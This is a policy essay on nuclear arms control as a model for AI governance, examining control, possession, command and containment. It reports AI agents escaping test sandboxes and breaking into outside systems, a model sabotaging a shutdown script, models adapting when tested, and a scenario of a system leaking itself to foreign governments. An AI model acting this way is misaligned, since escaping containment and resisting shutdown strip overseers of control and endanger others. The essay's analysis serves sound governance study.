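# Arms control and nonproliferation models for AI, and what they assume about control

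## How nuclear arms control became a model for AI

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build or use. Its present form developed around nuclear weapons, alongside nonproliferation and export control. Nonproliferation aims to keep more states and groups from acquiring a dangerous technology. Under export control, suppliers refuse to sell the technology or its ingredients to certain buyers. Over the past decade, researchers, officials and heads of technology companies have proposed governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in similar ways.

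Such proposals apply rules and institutions that states made for nuclear technology to AI. They also carry over an assumption about control. A warhead stays where its owner puts it and does nothing until its owner fires it, so an agreement that binds the owner also deals with the warhead. An AI system that works by itself for hours at a time may not fit this assumption, and how much of nuclear governance would still help in that case is an open question.

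### Arms control, nonproliferation and export control

In arms control, the parties limit their own weapons. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union both kept nuclear weapons, but each accepted a ceiling of 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and let the other's inspectors check.

Nonproliferation puts most of the burden on states that do not have the technology. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-armed states. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons on and to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody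 has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, these members may share in civilian nuclear technology.

Export control works without the buying country's consent. Seven industrial states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 as an informal arrangement rather than a treaty. Its members follow common guidelines for exporting missiles and missile parts, and they are strictest about rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more.

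The things an AI agreement could cover are unlike missiles. A developer trains an AI model by running a vast number of calculations over data. The number of calculations, called training compute, is usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP), and large amounts of it require thousands of specialised chips. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools, for instance by running programs or sending messages. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain.

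### The plans of 1946

Before 1945, few people had called for limits on a technology because it was dangerous in itself. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* cites one exception, proposals from the first half of the twentieth century to put air power under international control. Winston Churchill supported these proposals between the wars. Nuclear weapons brought such ideas wider attention.

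In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, then US under secretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, produced a report on the international control of atomic energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that nations hand the technology over to an international organisation. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), that organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The consultants did not trust a ban enforced only by inspectors. Much the same plants produce fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge each government's intentions. If only the international organisation could lawfully run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

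Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and it rejected the plan.

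Hatz reports two different lessons that writers on AI have drawn from this. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and they expect rivals to regard AI proposals as unfair for the same reason if they lock in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. But they are as interested in the fact that the plan got a hearing at all, in a period (1944 to 1951) when serious people considered ideas that would normally have sounded naive or extreme.

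States eventually built a weaker system. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered countries access to nuclear technology on condition that they did not use it for weapons, a plan that became known as Atoms for Peace. The IAEA followed in 1957 and the NPT in 1970. Governments kept their own reactors and enrichment plants, and the IAEA inspected them, an arrangement close to the one the consultants of 1946 had distrusted.

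Nuclear nonproliferation has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have the bomb within a decade, and today nine do. Nearly every other invention of the period has spread around the world, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Secrecy cannot explain the bomb's limited spread, because the knowledge got out early and countries as poor as North Korea and Pakistan used it to build their own.

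A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026 attributes many of the successes of nuclear nonproliferation to causes other than treaties. The essay also reached Russian readers through Minval Politika and Romanian readers through Digi24, under the title *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. In its account, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees with the threat of losing military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to withstand pressure and acquired them. If that account is right, copying the treaties for AI would reproduce only part of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and perhaps the smaller part.

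### From the IAEA to AI

The best-known proposal for an AI counterpart to the IAEA is *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published in May 2023. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. For projects above some threshold of capability or computing resources, an international authority would carry out inspections, require audits and restrict deployment. They listed the technical problem of making such a system safe separately and called it an open research question, so the IAEA comparison covered inspection but not control of the system itself.

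Other proposals drew on different parts of the nuclear order. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace plan, would have participating states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that don't join. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind suggested an agreement modeled on the NPT, under which only states with good enough domestic regulation could hold powerful chips.

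People who want to speed up AI development also draw on nuclear history. Rebecca Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2".

By 2026 the argument had spread well beyond specialists. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes or cars. Daalder quoted him in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* to support controlling AI as governments control nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argued against any AI arms control treaty in a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think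 tank. They argued that China favours such a treaty because it intends to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules, and because it knows it is behind in several critical areas. LaRoche and Panda’s *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

### Hatz's review of 43 studies

In 2025, Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, surveyed the academic side of this debate and found 43 studies that met her criteria. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", then added studies from the reference lists. To be included, a study had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, draw explicitly on nuclear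 history, theory or institutions, and make recommendations for AI. She excluded studies that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and studies that argued for extending existing law to AI weapons.

Hatz sorted them into four problem areas:

- the early development of transformative technologies, where studies look at the 1930s and 1940s. Toby Ord, for example, argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy will not keep AI rivals far behind, so developers cannot leave research on safety and control until the last moment;
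- international security and strategy, including deterrence and technology races. Stafford and colleagues modelled such a race and found that spending on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner;
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is a frequent model and most analyses also stress its limits;
- domestic safety regulation, which takes nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons as its precedent. One proposal would have developers show, before they proceed, that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

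She also noticed that earlier studies tended to look at the 1940s, when nobody knew whether control was possible, while more recent ones look at the IAEA, the NPT and later treaties. She suggests that AI may be moving too fast for research to settle on the right comparison.

Her main finding is that these writers use the nuclear comparison as more than a template. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, which help describe competition between AI powers even where the details differ. They also draw warnings from nuclear history, most often from the Baruch Plan. The comparison makes drastic ideas more respectable too, because governments once seriously discussed an international monopoly over a technology.

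The finding is plausible, but the selection of studies favors it. Hatz's criteria would exclude a critic who rejects the comparison in a few pages without working through a nuclear case, so the 43 studies lean towards people who thought nuclear history worth their time. She also does not count how many of them use the comparison in each way. The review shows what careful writers can do with the comparison, but it is weaker evidence of the comparison's effect in parliaments or newspapers.

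### The usual objections

Critics repeatedly cite a few differences between AI and nuclear technology, including that AI is general-purpose. Horowitz and Kahn made this point at length in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of fission in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses across the economy, most of them commercial, so a country without it could fall behind in almost everything, while a country without enriched uranium loses one source of electricity.

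Horowitz and Kahn add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. So there is no obvious line between states that have AI and states that do not. They allow that superintelligence might create such a line by giving its maker a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was specifically about superintelligence, so the two sides are to some extent discussing different technologies.

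AI is also harder to control because it is digital. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, and the few states that can supply these can withhold them. Horowitz and Kahn see the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which needs something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The only equivalent they find in AI is chips. A few firms dominate chip production, but smugglers have got advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for hardware. The models themselves are software, which companies profit from spreading. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observed that nuclear assets are easy to notice, while hardly anyone can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, pointed out that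 export controls on software and data also have a much worse record than controls on physical goods.

This objection is strong against controls on finished models but weaker against controls on hardware. Some studies in Hatz's review reach the opposite conclusion about chips. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that verification (gathering and judging evidence that a party is keeping an agreement) could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear arms if it focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in time.

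A third difference is that governments built nuclear weapons and still hold them, whereas private companies build AI, for profit and faster than governments can regulate it. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) drew the same contrast. This may be the least permanent of the differences, since a government can nationalise or license an industry. Daalder starts from the same fact and concludes that private control of such a technology should change.

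AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, in Minval Politika's translation, describes the use of the bomb in 1945 as the moment when fear turned into political action. The essay mentions recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The disclosures alarmed Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and had caused no large-scale harm, so they were unlikely to sustain the pressure needed for a lasting system of oversight.

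Horowitz and Kahn conclude that governments should instead look to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, which set standards for things many people use. Hatz replies that the critics misunderstand the purpose of the comparison. In Hatz's view, a theory of deterrence can clarify a rivalry over AI even if AI is unlike a warhead, and if a nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to learn why.

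That reply refutes the claim that the two fields are too different to compare, but it does not justify any particular nuclear template for AI. On the "IAEA for AI", Hatz's summary of the literature is close to Horowitz and Kahn's view. But Hatz counts it as a benefit that nuclear history makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, whereas Horowitz and Kahn think that such proposals raise false hopes of stopping the spread of models and take time away from more practical work.

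### Restricting AI and controlling it

The objections all concern how hard it is for outsiders to see who has AI, to keep others from getting it, or to find the political will to try. Hatz lists similar differences that recur in the literature: intangible software, rapid progress, private industry, difficult verification and disagreement about the risks. Hatz does not list the possibility that a system might act against the wishes of whoever holds it, although some of the studies touch on this, as in Ord's argument about leaving time for research on control.

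If governments overcame all of these difficulties, they would own the leading AI companies, know where every advanced chip and copy of the weights was, and agree that the danger was real. The rules would then apply to everyone who held advanced AI. But the holders might still be unable to get their systems to obey, and more inspectors would not solve that problem.

Opponents of arms control also tend to skip this step. Dodge and Hochberg predict in their National Institute for Public Policy paper that China would cheat. They have in mind a government that decides to break the rules and hides it. But if a government's AI agents broke the rules against orders, the government would not have chosen to cheat and might not know that the agents had broken the rules.

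That case stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026. Daalder reports that Anthropic found its models had escaped a closed test environment three times and attacked outside companies' systems. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped in a similar way and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies learned of the incidents only afterwards. Daalder presents this as a reason to control AI as governments control nuclear technology. But transferring the same agents to a government ministry would not by itself improve their behaviour.

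Some of the 2026 writing comes closer to addressing whether AI can be controlled. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, quotes a warning from July that automated AI research may outrun human control. In her War on the Rocks essay, Gibbons names command and control as a neglected part of the nuclear comparison, and she compares the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with a company head's power to release a model. Her concern is how much rests on one person's decision. For missiles, that is most of the problem, because a missile does not launch itself. Nuclear governance assumes that whoever holds a dangerous technology decides what it does and where it is. This controllability assumption could fail for AI even under a treaty that every government kept.

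## What control means, and what the models assume about it

"Control" has four senses that matter for the nuclear models, and a developer can control an AI system in one sense but not in another. The first, as in "arms control", is limits that states agree on. The second is possession, which means having a thing, so that others can use it only if the holder gives it up or loses it. The third is command, which means that the thing acts when, and only when, its authorised holder orders it to. The fourth is containment, which means that the thing and its copies stay where the holder puts them.

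For a warhead, possession, command and containment usually go together, but American officials still define command separately from the other two. The US Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* defines custody as responsibility for controlling the transfer and movement of a weapon and access to it, which covers possession and containment. Command falls under "use control", which the US Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines as the systems, devices or procedures that allow "timely authorized use" of a nuclear explosive while preventing or delaying an unauthorised detonation. Only the president can authorise use, according to a Department of Defense (2013) directive.

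An AI company can have one kind of control over its model without the others. It has possession while the weights are stored only on its own servers. If the model runs as an agent and ignores its instructions, the company lacks command. If the agent then copies the weights to someone else's computers, containment has failed too, although the company still has the original. All of this could happen while two governments fully complied with an agreed limit on training compute.

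### Control in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* forbids the five nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons or "control over such weapons" to anyone, and Article II forbids all other members to receive either. The text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, does not define control.

The gap has caused a long dispute over the American nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American forces keep custody of them in peacetime, but under NATO policy crews from the host countries could be authorized to use them in a war. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, examined whether the treaty allows this. Dictionaries did not settle the question because they define control both as "restraining or directing influence" and as having power over something,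 and an ally with one voice among many in nuclear planning might or might not qualify.

The negotiators of the 1960s had also disagreed about this. Britain's delegate said that proliferation occurs when a state without nuclear weapons acquires an "independent capability to fire" them, without needing a nuclear power's agreement. The Soviet Union also wanted to bar such states from owning the weapons or taking part in decisions to use them, though its proposals did not stop a nuclear power from stationing weapons abroad under its own command. India, Burma and others wanted a ban without exceptions. Hood finds that American drafters then deliberately chose ambiguous wording so that NATO's arrangements could continue without Soviet endorsement. The United States published its interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 states had signed.

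Hayashi writes in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited* that states at first accepted the stationing of American bombs because the host country gained neither ownership nor control of them. Hood disputes Hayashi's conclusion that the treaty permits nuclear sharing. She argues that the text and the negotiating record rule out transferring control in wartime but do not settle whether stationing, training and joint planning are allowed.

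All of these readings assume that some government has authority over each bomb. The dispute was over which government has it and how large a share of the decision counts as control. In Articles I and II, then, control means authority over an object, and neither article deals with an object that acts without orders. Article I would not cover theft either, because a state that loses a bomb to thieves has not transferred it, though Article II would forbid another member to keep the bomb. Article III extends safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities that a state carries out "under its control anywhere", which also assumes that a state is in control.

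An AI treaty with the same wording would bar a government from handing model weights to an ally, but it would not fully cover a transfer that the model itself arranged. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a speculative scenario by Lukas Gloor in which a superintelligent system sends its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, with a promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted the offer would be in breach, but the state the system came from would have transferred nothing and might not know that anything had left.

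### The argument behind the templates

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI", a nonproliferation treaty or a chip embargo differ a good deal, but they share an argument that their authors seldom write out in full:

1. The danger exists only where some state, or a firm under its law, possesses the technology.
2. The technology does only what its holder orders.
3. So what the technology does is the holder's act.
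4. So binding, denying or deterring the holders contains the danger.

Step 1 needs possessors whom governments can identify and reach. This has mostly been true for nuclear weapons, because making the material takes large plants. It is true for AI as long as training a powerful model takes thousands of chips and the developer keeps the weights secure. If the system copies itself to computers its owner doesn't control, step 1 fails first. Whoever owns those computers is still a possessor in a thin sense, but may not know the copy is there. An agreement among the known developers would not cover the copy.

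Step 2 requires command, so it fails first if an agent acts without orders while still on its owner's servers, for example by using its network connection to attack a hospital. Inspectors who counted chips and copies of the weights would find nothing missing.

Step 3 follows from step 2, but it can also be based on a legal rule. States could agree to hold each government responsible for what the AI systems under its jurisdiction do, whether or not the government ordered it. The rule would give governments a reason to be careful, but it would not make the systems obey them.

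Step 4 works only if holders can comply. Suppose one government threatens to retaliate if another's AI agents enter its power grid. The threat deters a government that is considering an attack. But if the agents are acting on their own and the government cannot stop them, it cannot avoid the retaliation. The threat could even make matters worse by giving that government a reason to hide what its agents have done.

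However, part of step 4 still holds without command. A government can keep a promise not to train systems above some size even if those systems would not have obeyed it, because it never builds them. Limits on building AI therefore depend less on command than limits on using it do, but they still depend on possession, because someone has to be able to find the builders.

The table applies the premises to six cases. Pathogens and worms are there because both spread without further orders.

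| Case | Does a known party possess it? | Does it act only on orders? | Does it stay where its holder puts it? | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead in an arsenal | Yes, a government | Almost always | Yes, unless people move it | Nowhere, apart from accidents and disobedience |
| Stolen plutonium | No, a thief or an unknown buyer | Yes, it is inert until someone builds a bomb | Yes | Step 1: the holder exists, but no agreement binds the holder |
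| Pathogen | A laboratory before release, nobody afterwards | No | No, it multiplies in its hosts | Steps 1 and 2, after release |
| Computer worm | Its author at first, then owners of infected machines who may not know | It follows its code but waits for no further order | No, it copies itself | Step 1, and step 2 if it does more than its author meant |
| AI agent on its owner's servers | Yes, usually a company | Not reliably | Yes, while the barriers hold | Step 2 |
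| AI agent running elsewhere | Perhaps nobody who knows it | Depends on who or what started it | Not reliably | Step 1, and often step 2 |

The last row combines two situations. In one, a thief has stolen the weights and is running an agent that does what the thief wants. This resembles stolen plutonium, except that the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. In the other, the agent has left by itself, so there is no thief to find, and the only way to reach the agent is to find the hardware it runs on.

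The table also shows why people who agree on most of the facts disagree about the nuclear comparison. Writers who worry mainly about governments and terrorists using AI have in mind a holder who gives orders, so for them the argument works fairly well once its supporters have dealt with the difficulty of counting software. For writers who worry about disobedient systems, the argument fails at step 2, before counting becomes an issue.

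### Nuclear weapons were never perfectly controlled

A defender of the nuclear models can reply that the controllability assumption was never fully true of nuclear weapons either. Governments have lived with unreliable command for more than seventy years and still negotiated useful treaties, so arms control does not require perfect control.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that the underlying problem of nuclear command is an "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy that thought it could disable them would be tempted to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority, since a single detonation could set off an escalation that nobody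 could stop.

Measures that serve one aim can damage the other. If a president gives commanders advance authority to launch, an enemy gains less by killing the president, but a confused commander may launch by mistake. Locks on the weapons reduce that risk, but the code to open them may not arrive in time. The US Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) covers both dangers, "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use".

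The best-known lock is the permissive action link, a device that blocks the firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. In the later Cold War, the United States fitted these links to weapons kept in remote places near possible battlefields, so that a thief or a rogue unit could not fire them. Feaver notes that members of Congress pressed for the links.

Other devices guard against accidents. American warheads contain switches called stronglinks, which keep electrical energy away from the parts needed to detonate. A stronglink lets energy through only when it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses. Modern safety rules require two independent stronglinks for each firing set. One responds to the weapon's intended flight path, and the other to a signal of human intent, which a person must enter and the weapon cannot store. In a fire or crash, a part called a weaklink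 should fail before the stronglinks do, leaving the weapon inoperable. The Department of Defense's design rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident.

These figures are design requirements, and they cover only some of the ways control can fail. The Department of Defense admitted in its 1990s safety manual that protective measures "do not provide absolute assurance". Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), new and refurbished weapons "must" have features that prevent a nuclear detonation after an unauthorised act, but only "should" have features that prevent deliberate unauthorised use.

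Feaver puts more weight on people and procedures than on devices. He told the senators that past reviews had found problems in the rules and in human behaviour more often than in the hardware. He also described a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that the commanders may not know about or understand.

Scott Sagan's research goes further. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, went through formerly classified archives and found what Princeton University Press, his publisher, calls a hidden history of "close calls". He gives three reasons why such organisations cannot become fully safe in *Limits of safety*, a summary of his argument:

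- The organisations are so complex that extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, as when a main alarm and its backup run off the same cable.
- They are tightly coupled, so that when one system fails, others quickly follow.
- Their members have interests of their own to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents and near-accidents.

Sagan was arguing against a school of researchers who study "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers, that do dangerous work with few accidents. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan fairly summarises their view. They think a well-designed organisation can make up for human weakness, and they do not assume that people are perfectly rational. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that such findings apply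 to complex, high-risk systems. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, but this does not settle the matter because either good organisation or good luck could explain it.

Nuclear treaties presupposed that control would rarely fail and that a government could usually restore it, not that obedience would be perfect. Governments worked hard to make that true. Feaver points out that for decades they could have built a launch system with no people in it, but every generation of strategic leaders thought this would be extremely foolhardy. The Soviet Union came closest with its Perimeter system, which could pass launch authority downwards if an attack had cut off the leadership, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

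States' control over warheads is therefore partly a design choice. AI developers might be able to make the same choice, but they would sacrifice much more usefulness. A locked warhead deters as well as an unlocked one if the enemy believes the unlock code will arrive. But an AI agent that waits for an order before every step is of little use, because companies buy agents so that nobody has to give those orders.

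In her War on the Rocks essay, Gibbons applies the nuclear standard to AI. The American term for this standard is "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should have the same surety as nuclear weapons, but she doubts that this is possible. Nuclear-armed states guard their weapons with soldiers, whereas AI companies earn money by distributing their models widely. She suggests stricter security for test environments, possible delays to the public release of more capable models, and strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

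Gibbons also compares a president who can order a nuclear launch with a company head who can release a model. She notes that the president can be impeached or removed under the 25th Amendment, and that officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the company head has no democratic mandate and faces few consequences. This is a good argument about authority, but releasing a model is more like handing out weapons than launching them, because other people then decide what the model does. Requiring a second person to approve the release also would not help anyone predict how an agent will behave during a test, before there is any release to approve.

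### Disobedience and malfunction

According to the Modern War Institute essay, even a doomsday device that goes off by mistake is a "rudimentary object", while an AI system may be an actor with a will of its own. The essay concludes that nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also requires controlling a system that could outwit its makers. Philosophers and engineers often describe this as the difference between a tool, which acts only when a person uses it, and an agent, which chooses its own steps towards a goal.

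A sceptic can accept all of this and still call the agent's behaviour a malfunction. Developers train many systems by rewarding results that stand in for what they want. If a system finds an unintended way to earn the reward, the developer has built a faulty product, like a manufacturer whose brakes fail, and the system does not need a will for this to happen. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile.

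The sceptic may well be right about who should pay, but the comparison with brakes is misleading when the question is how to prevent the harm. Designers of stronglinks choose a pattern of pulses that lightning and static electricity are very unlikely to produce. They can estimate the risk because lightning does not try another pattern when the first one fails. An agent blocked from its goal may look for a way round the barrier, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did. The chance that a barrier fails then depends on how capable the agent is, so a test of last year's agents may be a poor guide to this year's. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

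A broken warhead also usually does less than a working one, whereas an agent with the wrong goal keeps all its skills and applies them to that goal. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one is a fault in all of them. This is an extreme case of the hidden shared weakness that Sagan found in backup devices. If a company used a second copy of the model to monitor the first, both would have the same fault.

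It is harder to establish how often current systems disobey. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, report a 2025 experiment in which the research group Palisade tried to shut down several models mid-task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The drop suggests that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions. But o3 disobeyed a direct order in those 7 runs, although the test was contrived and the model is now old.

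Dodge and Hochberg conclude that an arms control framework for AI would have to treat the models as "potentially exercising agency". This conclusion helps their case, since they oppose such a framework. They note that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote that part of the paper and that they edited it. The conclusion is still reasonable, and it is a problem for a treaty modelled on the NPT, because states would have to make promises about the behaviour of something that cannot be a party to the treaty.

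Nuclear command does contain agents of a kind, its officers, who can misunderstand orders, disobey them or collude. Governments have long experience of guarding against this. The US military screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons, re-examines them periodically, and never lets anyone have access to a weapon alone. Rules for AI agents could borrow from these practices, for example by splitting a dangerous permission between systems trained by different developers. But screening an officer relies on a life history and on motives that other people broadly understand, and developers have no equally good way to find out why a model behaves as it does. An agent that escapes with a copy of its own weights also takes the dangerous capability with it, whereas an officer who deserts leaves the missile behind.

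## Possession: what can be counted

Nuclear inspectors check possession mainly by bookkeeping. They can check whether the material for a bomb is still where a government said it was, but they cannot see what the government intends. Several proposals would apply the same method to AI chips, for which it works much better than for model weights.

### How the IAEA accounts for plutonium and uranium

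A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons signs an agreement that puts all nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. The state first declares what it has. For each plant, it fills in a questionnaire on the layout, the quantity and form of the material, and the material's route through the building. For a new plant, the first answers are due as soon as the state decides to build it. The IAEA uses the answers to divide the plant into accounting zones, called material balance areas, and to choose where to measure what enters and leaves.

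The operator keeps a running account of the material in each area and periodically measures everything on hand. Inspectors then check the result. They can identify and count some material as separate units, such as fuel assemblies, but powders, liquids and gases need weighing and analysis. Plutonium gives off heat, so measuring a sample's heat helps show how much plutonium it contains. Inspectors also send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories.

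One equation compares the account with the measurement:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left. The operator measures 512 kg, so 8 kg is missing.

If the plutonium is in numbered containers, the gap should be zero, and inspectors will look for a lost container or a mistake in the records. If the plant handles powder or solution, the IAEA expects some gap, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks in pipes and filters. Inspectors then have to compare the 8 kg with the uncertainty of the whole balance. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kg, errors alone would produce a gap this large about once in 30,000 balances. With a standard deviation of 6 kg, that rises to about once in 11, and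 nobody could tell theft from measurement error. A government that knew this could hide a diversion within the expected error.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

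Inspectors also need to find a loss in time. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming that the state had already built the necessary workshops and tested everything else:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
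| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months |

An older IAEA text, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, set the goal that detection time should be about as long as conversion time. It allowed more time in states where the IAEA had concluded that there was no undeclared material. The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes detection time more loosely, as the time available to detect a step toward a bomb. The IAEA uses it to plan how often inspectors visit.

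Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it cannot prevent theft. Inspectors can leave a reactor core sealed while the reactor runs, sometimes for 18 months, and check the fuel when the operator next opens the core. They have to allow for tricks such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another plant for the inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

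All of this tests what a state has declared. Some states turned out to have undeclared material at undeclared sites as well, so in 1993 the IAEA began a programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol report more, including exports of certain equipment and materials such as reactor-grade graphite, and give inspectors access to more places. The IAEA can then judge whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. If it finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999.

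The five recognised nuclear powers do not accept the full system. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered only "selected facilities" in those countries. They may also withdraw material from safeguards. Most of the leading AI companies are in two of the five, the United States and China. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the IAEA's model applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have not submitted to anything so invasive.

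Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Their task was easier because they were looking for only one class of missile, and a missile is hard to hide in a truck.

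### The same balance for model weights

Suppose an AI company starts the year with 500 authorised copies of a model's weights on its servers. It adds 100 and deletes 80. It should have 520, and an inspector finds 520. But in March an employee copied the weights onto a drive and took it home, so there are 521 copies in the world.

The equation works for plutonium because a stolen kilogram is no longer in the store. Copying model weights removes nothing, so the balance stays at zero after a theft. Even confirming that each of the 520 copies was complete and unaltered would not reveal the theft. The company could log every copy it made, but an employee who copies the weights without permission will try to avoid being logged.

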